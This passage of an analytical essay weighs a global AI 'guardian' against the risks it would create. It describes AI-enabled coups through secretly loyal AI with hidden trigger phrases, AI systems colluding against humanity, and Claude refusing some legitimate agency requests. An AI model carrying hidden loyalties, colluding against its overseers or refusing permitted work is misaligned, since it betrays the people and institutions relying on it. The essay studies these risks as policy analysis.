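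The guardian's founders could require it to act only on evidence that human judges could understand. That would keep the courts useful, but the guardian would have to let some attackers go because it could not explain how it had identified them. Stopping those attackers is one of the main advantages a superhuman guardian would have over human police with good AI tools.

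## Are the risks of a guardian smaller than the risks it would prevent?

P6 is the premise that an AI guardian would remove more risk than it created. Despotism, lock-in and mission creep count against this premise. A small group might also seize the guardian, the guardian might make the same mistake everywhere at once, or the struggle to build it might start a war.

### How could a small group take control?

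Coup plotters and dictators normally depend on soldiers and officials. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a few people, or just one, seize power without such help, even in an established democracy.

They describe three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The leaders of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that pass every security test and carry out a coup once the army deploys them. Or a few insiders could keep sole access to an AI with superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use it to gain power step by step.

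A guardian would make each route to a takeover more dangerous, because plotters who took over the guardian would control surveillance and enforcement everywhere. If they took over one country's army instead, they would still face the armies of other countries.

Secret loyalty is hard to detect by testing. Suppose a builder trained the guardian to obey anyone who gave it six secret words, each from a list of 10,000. There would be 10²⁴ possible phrases, and testers who tried a million every second for a century would cover about three billionths of them. Researchers might find the hidden instruction by studying the model's inner workings, but they cannot yet do so reliably.

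The formula for outside attackers also applies to insiders. If twenty people could each take over the guardian alone, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying in any year, the chance of a takeover would be 2 per cent a year and about 86 per cent over a century. If a takeover required two of them to try in the same year, and they decided independently, the chance over a century would fall to about 2 per cent. But plotters recruit each other, so the true figure would be higher.

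Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI to seize power, audits of AI systems for secret loyalties, and access to the most capable systems for several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A world authority would struggle to follow the last recommendation, because it would have power over all the suppliers.

### What else could go wrong?

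A world government would create what Bostrom calls a "single point of failure". He has in mind a harmful ideology taking it over, but an honest mistake could spread in the same way. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and it refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and the agency could have used another model in the meantime. But if a guardian wrongly classed a new method of making vaccines as a black ball, every country would lose the method, and no laboratory could lawfully run the experiments that would show it was safe.

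Rivals might attack a guardian project before it was finished, as they might any bid for dominance, because a country close to succeeding would probably have AI good enough to threaten its rivals' weapons. Bostrom notes that advances in sensors, drones and AI already threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals. He also quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a time in the Cold War when the Americans could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were.

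### Who limits a state's use of AI?

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 tested who can limit what a government does with AI. The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only by contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

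In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive defended the decision in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but thought existing AI was too unreliable to control them and lacked the judgement of professional troops.

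The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to letting a supplier decide. The news site Common Dreams quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as refusing to let "ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the military.

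When Anthropic still refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might enable spying or sabotage, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

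On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also held that a supplier's motives did not matter, looking at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

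On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case about who should decide. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that the military faces operational uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Amodei himself accepts that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. Executives who could switch off part of an army would hold power that no voter gave them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that AI companies' leaders might abuse such power.

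In practice, the company's limits were weak because the government could use other suppliers. Hegseth had instructed in January that all the department's AI contracts must permit "any lawful use". On 31 August the Pentagon announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on its internal AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Biddle (2026) found in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military had wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates". The request may have been innocent, since the disease agency's trouble with Claude shows that refusals can obstruct legitimate work. But soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and an AI that almost never refuses would not provide that protection.

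If suppliers cannot set the limits, the law has to. "Any lawful use" restrains the Pentagon only because Congress and the courts can decide what is lawful. In this dispute, the courts took almost six months to give a first judgment and then disagreed. A guardian that wrote its own rules could make any use lawful. One American dispute is thin evidence about a world authority, but it suggests that a guardian's limits would have to come from an institution the guardian did not control.

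### How could anyone weigh the two risks?

A simple model shows what P6 requires. A guardian is worth building if

(*c* − *c*′)*D* > (*g* − *g*₀)*T* + *K*

Here *c* is the chance that civilization is devastated without a guardian, and *c*′ is the chance with one. The chance of a lasting tyranny is *g* with a guardian and *g*₀ without one. *D* and *T* measure how bad devastation and lasting tyranny would be, and *K* measures the harm from the transition and from lost self-government. The left side is the expected harm the guardian prevents, and the right side is the expected harm it adds. All four chances must cover the same period.

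Suppose, purely for illustration, that *c* is 20 per cent, *c*′ is 2 per cent, *g* is 15 per cent, *g*₀ is 5 per cent and *K* is zero. The guardian then lowers the chance of devastation by 18 percentage points and raises the chance of tyranny by 10. If tyranny is as bad as devastation, the guardian reduces expected harm overall, because it prevents 0.18*D* and adds 0.10*D*. If tyranny is three times as bad, the guardian adds 0.30*D* and so increases expected harm. The harm prevented equals the harm added when tyranny is 1.8 times as bad as devastation.

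Changing one number at a time can move that break-even point a long way.

| Illustrative assumption | Fall in chance of devastation | Rise in chance of tyranny | Guardian wins if *T* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 18 points | 10 points | 1.8*D* |
| Devastation is less likely anyway (*c* = 10%) | 8 points | 10 points | 0.8*D* |
| The guardian misses more attacks (*c*′ = 10%) | 10 points | 10 points | 1.0*D* |
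| Tyranny is more likely anyway (*g*₀ = 12%) | 18 points | 3 points | 6.0*D* |
| The guardian is easier to seize (*g* = 35%) | 18 points | 30 points | 0.6*D* |

The earlier evidence about attackers leaves *c* very uncertain, and a *c*′ as low as 2 per cent is optimistic given the limits of surveillance. Caplan's guesses imply that totalitarianism is about 25 percentage points more likely in a world with one country than in a world that keeps all its countries, although his figures cover a thousand years.

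The table also shows the best reply to critics who stress tyranny. If AI makes coups easy, *g*₀ may be high even without a guardian, so the alternative to a guardian may not be the free world these critics often assume. A guardian would then add less to the danger, and might even reduce it by stopping coups. This reply holds only if taking over the guardian would be at least as hard for plotters as taking over governments one by one.

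*K* could be positive or negative. Bostrom says people who believe everything they do is on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". But he also suggests that strong global governance could prevent ordinary wars, reduce military spending, promote trade and lead to more help for the world's poor. If those benefits were large enough, *K* would be negative and count in the guardian's favour.

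War during the transition could easily outweigh the guardian's benefits. With the original numbers and *T* equal to *D*, the net benefit is only 0.08*D*, so an attempt to build the guardian would do more harm than good if it carried more than an 8 per cent chance of a devastating war.

P6 is true for some plausible numbers and false for others, so its supporters, Goertzel included, need to defend particular numbers. The model also compares the guardian with whatever would happen without one. If narrower measures could halve *c*, the guardian's benefit would be limited to reducing the risk that remained.

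### Is a recoverable disaster enough?

Bostrom sets his threshold below extinction, which creates a difficulty for P6. He also describes a stricter version of his hypothesis, the "existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis", which covers only human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

The lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, since many more events could kill 15 per cent of humanity than could kill everyone. But it also lowers *D*, because survivors of such a disaster could rebuild. Preventing it is therefore a weaker reason than preventing extinction to accept a permanent guardian, under which people might never regain their freedom.

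A rough calculation shows how much the length of a tyranny matters. If 1.2 billion people died and each lost 40 years of life, the world would lose 48 billion years of life. A tyranny over 8.2 billion people for a century would affect 820 billion years of life. If it made each of those years 6 per cent worse, the total loss would be the same, and at about 11 per cent the guardian in the original example would be the worse choice. For a tyranny that lasted a thousand years, about 1 per cent would be enough. The calculation understates the disaster because it leaves out the survivors' suffering and the collapse of the economy, but a long enough tyranny would outweigh even a much larger *D*.

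The argument from recovery is weaker if a black ball allows no defence, which may be true of easy nukes, because each recovery would bring the danger back. Repeated devastation could last as long as a tyranny. So the case for an irreversible guardian is much stronger if the danger is permanent than if a vaccine or better defence could end it.

Supporters may also fairly say that some of the disasters a guardian prevents would end in extinction, but they should then count the two outcomes separately instead of combining the probability of the milder one with the harm of the worse one. Suppose that 19 of the 20 percentage points in *c* represent recoverable devastation and one represents extinction, that extinction is a hundred times as bad, and that the guardian cuts both risks by nine-tenths. It now prevents an expected harm of about 1.07*D*, nearly six times as much as before. But if it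 still raises the chance of tyranny by 10 points, it reduces expected harm overall only if lasting tyranny is less than about 11 per cent as bad as extinction. Caring greatly about future generations is a reason to fear lasting tyranny as well as extinction, because the regime might rule those generations.

### Should the world build early or wait?

Bostrom thinks it is risky to put off the choice until a black ball appears, because a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, not counting the time needed to win political support. He imagines that a leading laboratory published a paper last week and a blogger is now posting a simple way to turn the paper's result into a weapon of mass destruction. The warning time could even be negative if many people denied the danger, or if explaining it publicly would help attackers.

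Rapid technological progress would make hasty decisions more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the twentieth century's events happen ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

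A surveillance system built in advance and kept on standby would avoid this haste, but it would also create what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". A would-be dictator usually has to build a police state first, which gives opponents time to resist, but this system would only need to be switched on.

Bostrom replies that a careful early project might prevent a worse one built in a panic. He adds that even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection against Type-1 threats.

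The first part of his reply works only if a panic is likely enough. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the chance of leading to tyranny is 10 per cent for a careful system and 40 per cent for a hurried one. If the careful system fully replaces the hurried one, building early lowers the risk of tyranny only if the chance of a panic is above 25 per cent. But a panic could also corrupt a careful system. If it added 20 percentage points to that system's risk, the chance of a panic would have to exceed 50 per cent.

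The Anthropic case is a small sign that careful limits may not last long. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million that included both restrictions. By January 2026 Hegseth was requiring "any lawful use" in every AI contract. A change of policy was enough to make the old limits unacceptable, even though no black ball had appeared in those six months.

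Waiting to build a guardian is valuable because people may learn that they do not need one. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a devastating technology will appear, that a guardian would stop it perfectly, and that building one raises the chance of tyranny by 10 points, whether it is built now or later. If tyranny and devastation are equally bad, waiting is better than building now only if the chance of finishing the guardian in time is more than 56 per cent. If a rushed guardian raises the chance of tyranny by 40 points instead, the chance of finishing in time must be more than 83 per cent. Bostrom's short warning times would make either figure hard to reach. But if tyranny is three times as bad as devastation, waiting is better even with no hope of finishing in time, because building the guardian now would do more expected harm than the technology itself.

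Acting early is therefore easiest to justify for preparations that people could later undo. Governments could agree on emergency rules, train inspectors and design a system with divided control without putting anyone under surveillance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also favours early work on institutions, partly because people may accept a fair division of power more readily before they know who will come out ahead. Such preparations would shorten the delay in an emergency, but not to the hours or days that Bostrom fears might be all the time available.

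## Can the danger be reduced without a global guardian?

P3 is the premise that narrower measures give only partial protection. This is clearly true of each measure alone, since an air filter does not stop a bomb and a treaty between governments does not bind a lone attacker. But several partial measures might together remove most of the danger. A guardian would then have little left to do, and its risks would be harder to justify.

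### Can defence come first?

Even if protection cannot arrive before the danger, differential technological development can shorten the gap between them. Suppose a new weapon brings a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each month until a defence exists. The total risk is 21 per cent if the defence takes two years and 11 per cent if it takes one. Bostrom argues that even a month could matter, so a scientist cannot excuse dangerous work by saying that somebody else would have done it eventually.

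Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has turned this principle into a political programme. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls it "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up the development of technologies that make defence easier, without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks the two aims support each other because free societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects conflict until the strongest party takes charge.

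He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Buildings filter their air, and pocket devices can detect the new virus. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay home if they test positive. That is enough to end an outbreak that might have been five times as bad as Covid-19 twenty years earlier. These defences would work whether the virus came from an animal or a terrorist, so nobody would have to identify an attacker in time.

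*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) applies the idea to the story in which Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI becomes vastly more powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though the story includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce spread 18-fold, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

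That result requires almost everyone to be protected. If each measure covered only half of the occasions when people infect each other, independently of the other measures, the three factors would fall to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2, and the total reduction to a factor of about 2.9. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so measles would still spread quickly. Incomplete protection might stop a moderately contagious virus but fail against one designed to spread.

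Buterin says that a biological war against AI would be extremely dangerous even with his defences, but that a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already held a powerful position. That chance would do less to deter the apocalyptic residual, who have accepted that they may lose everything. His defences depend on local authorities that a hostile AI does not control, computers it cannot hack, and a public it has not persuaded to give up.

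In an online discussion, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepts that such defences might prevent a sudden total victory, but he doesn't think they would prevent defeat in a longer war. France could protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. He also fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, who has studied AI-enabled coups, replies that an AI takeover and the building of physical defences would both take years, so a six-month delay seems acceptable.

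Buterin's approach relies on several AI systems keeping one another in check. Lukas Finnveden, who worked with Davidson on research about coups, warns that if none of the systems shared human aims, they might overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Davidson answers that one of them might do better by exposing the others in return for a reward. No evidence yet shows whether they would collude or expose one another.

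### Does protection reach the people who need it?

Defence may eventually have the advantage in software. Buterin expects developers to use AI to find nearly all the serious flaws in their programs before releasing them, which would leave little for attackers with the same tools to find. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for "resilience" in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that an AI model often lacks the context needed to determine whether a request is harmful. For example, an email it writes might be used for honest marketing or for fraud. They would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as in email filters and secure software. They oppose restricting AI to a few companies because this creates single points of failure. They expect AI to transform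 society over decades, which would give people time to adapt. If discoveries are misused within weeks, much of that adaptation would come too late.

Even a defence that already exists may go unused. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann say in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that researchers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure computer systems since the 1960s and 1970s, but that an industry worth trillions of dollars runs on insecure foundations. They suggest replacing these gradually, much as owners strengthen old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate. They doubt that a disaster would help, because they expect frightened organizations to spend more on the familiar methods that had just failed.

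There may not be time for gradual replacement. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned of a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

People also leave defences unused because of cost. Nielsen observes that markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. Suppose that filtering the air in an office costs $100 a year for each worker, saves the employer $60 in sick leave, and saves families and strangers $90 in illness. Society would gain $50, but the employer would lose $40, so it would have no reason to buy the filter without a subsidy.

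Nielsen thinks Bostrom and Buterin both leave this problem unsolved. He suggests, among other things, taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, perhaps including an "AI danger tax". The rate would be hard to set for harms that have not happened yet, and the tax would be hard to collect from anonymous projects that give their models away. Nielsen is also uneasy that solving technological problems with more technology shifts power to the people who build it.

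Buterin suggests legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. Hospitals and laboratories would then have a reason to secure their machines. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If a disaster killed 1.2 billion people, damages of only $10,000 for each death would come to $12 trillion, far more than any company is worth. Liability therefore does much more to encourage precautions against ordinary accidents than against the worst ones.

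### How far do biological controls reach?

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. This could stop an attacker who needs specialist material without anyone watching the rest of the population. But if some companies don't check their orders, an attacker can look for one of them.

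The law had not closed this gap by the start of 2026. American rules issued in 2024 required institutions with federal research money to buy from sellers that screen their orders, but did not require every seller to screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. British guidance was voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require checks on orders and customers.

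Controls on laboratories have similar gaps. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened its checks on people who work with listed pathogens. Bostrom argues that people with bad intentions can look for a country with looser rules, and that the controls still focus on samples of dangerous organisms, although information and equipment are increasingly the greater concern.

These measures are most useful against a Type-1 danger while it still requires scarce materials or rare skills. They would do nothing against easy nukes and little against a state that runs its own laboratories, as the Soviet Union did.

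### Could enforcement work without a centre?

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann accept that preventing biological attacks might require as much monitoring as a surveillance state carries out, but they want to avoid creating one. They propose that automated agents search for warning signs and reveal information to people only when it meets criteria that everyone has agreed in advance. The agents would also watch one another. An early experiment, the US National Security Agency's ThinThread programme, encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections.

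The three writers also discuss an "active shield", a network of machines that would detect attacks and respond physically. Several parties would design it openly and switch it on at the same time. The writers say the shield would hold an "effective monopoly of force" and act against any watcher that malfunctioned. It would therefore still be a global guardian, though with divided control. Dividing control might make it harder to capture, but people would still need a way to change its rules or shut it down.

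Buterin favours a narrower agreement between states, a treaty on the most advanced AI hardware. He suggests fitting industrial AI chips with a component that stops them unless three international bodies all sign an approval each week. Each approval would cover every chip, so nobody could keep a favoured company's chips running while shutting down the rest. The aim would be to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency, without monitoring personal computers.

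This switch could prevent some dangerous AI projects and give people time to prepare, but it would not catch a person with a pathogen. It might also go off by accident. If each body had a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing its signature in any week, at least one would miss a signature in about 14 per cent of years. Dangerous work might also come to need less hardware. Buterin notes that a California bill set a threshold of $100 million in training costs, while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

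*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence instead of consent. If one state seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference and, if that failed, attack its data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". It also recommends that states keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, because the threat of sabotage does little to deter small groups.

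This scheme requires states to act before a rival succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. States would have to judge how close a secret project was to success. A state that misjudged this could lose its independence by acting too late, or start a war over a harmless project by acting too early. The scheme might discourage an AI race, but it might also create the Type-2a danger it is meant to prevent.

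At the other extreme, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a worldwide ban on other such projects. Like the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, MAGIC would control one technology instead of policing everyone. It would end the race among its members but would need a way to deal with states that refused to join. It would also create the kind of single dominant AI project that Buterin fears, because others might be unable to resist if its AI went wrong.

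Existing oversight is much weaker than any of these schemes. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies have agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The European Union's AI Act has legal force, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their providers. But the Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes. Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt their own forces from safety rules. Neither the accord nor the Act gives anyone the power to inspect every laboratory in the world or to disarm a state.

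### What did the cryptography discovery show?

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI handled a dangerous discovery without a world authority. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic 2026), the companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They also brought forward their own move to "post-quantum" cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027. These newer standards are meant to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics that does not have the same weaknesses.

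The US National Security Agency had already urged operators of sensitive systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

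The companies did not keep every weakness secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks, neither of which affected any system in use.

A replacement already existed, which helped greatly. The US standards agency had published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", meaning code-breaking (quoted in Willison, 2026). Companies can also send the new protection to millions of devices in a software update, and a government can tell people to install it without explaining how the old protection fails.

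The small number of discoverers helped too. When many people can each release something dangerous, the least cautious of them decides what happens, a related problem that Bostrom calls the "unilateralist's curse". If each laboratory that makes a discovery has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it secret, the discovery will stay secret about 90 per cent of the time with two laboratories, but only 36 per cent of the time with twenty.

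But this was an easier problem than a black ball. British officials expected the threat to remain beyond the reach of criminals, and nobody suggested that it could devastate civilization. The outcome is also still uncertain. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a short time, so others may soon do the same, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones. Britain's deadline for moving its highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030. Until each system moves, its safety depends partly on other people not making the discovery or not misusing it.

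A biological discovery would rarely have such a quick remedy, because nobody can make a whole population immune overnight. After scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, it took almost eleven months for a Western government to authorize a vaccine that had completed large trials, and much longer to vaccinate most of the world. Officials might also have to explain what they feared so that doctors and laboratories could prepare, and the explanation could help an attacker.

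However, some biological dangers resemble software flaws. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that DNA sellers' screening software often missed them. Before publishing, the team warned the sellers and the US government and helped develop a fix. It also restricted access to the most sensitive details. This worked because an attacker would still have had to order DNA from a seller, and the sellers could update their software. The improved software still missed some redesigned sequences, and if an attacker could have used ordinary materials, there would have been no screening software to update.

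### Would a guardian cover the gaps?

No single alternative covers all four types of vulnerability.

| Measure | Where it helps most | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive technology | Type-1, especially pandemics and hacking | No good defence exists, or too few people use it |
| Taxes and liability | Type-2b and ordinary accidents | States will not impose them, or the harm is too large to pay for |
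| DNA screening and laboratory checks | Type-1, while materials or skills are scarce | Ingredients are common, or a state is the attacker |
| Verified agreements | Type-2a and some of Type-2b | States refuse to join or can hide violations |
| Threats of sabotage | Type-2a, in a race to build AI | Individuals are the danger, or the threat starts a war |

Bostrom replies that such protection "covers only special subsets of scenarios, and might be temporary". He is right that the narrower measures leave gaps, and they might all fail against easy nukes.

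A guardian would also leave gaps. It could miss attacks that were quick or used an unknown technology, whereas an air filter can remove an unidentified virus. Type-0 accidents would remain possible. Bostrom allows in a footnote that either of his remedies could increase the world's total vulnerability. For example, world leaders with powerful surveillance might be more prone to foolish decisions that lead to Type-0 accidents.

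The guardian would therefore add the most protection where an attack used common materials and no defence worked, but the preparations were slow and visible. It would also help where a state refused inspection and the guardian was strong enough to force the state to accept it. These cases could be important, but they are far fewer than all the dangers that narrower measures might miss.

The benefit of a guardian depends on how much risk narrower measures can remove and how many of the remaining disasters it could stop. In the previous section's illustrative example, a guardian cut the chance of devastation from 20 per cent to 2 and raised the chance of lasting tyranny by 10 percentage points. Suppose instead that narrower measures had already cut the chance of devastation to 11 per cent, and that the guardian could stop nine-tenths of the remaining disasters, but only in the half of cases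 with slow and visible preparations. It would then prevent only about 5 percentage points of risk. If it still raised the chance of tyranny by 10 points, it would be worth building only if tyranny were less than half as bad as devastation. If narrower measures removed just 2 points and the guardian could stop nine-tenths of all remaining disasters, it would prevent about 16 points of risk.
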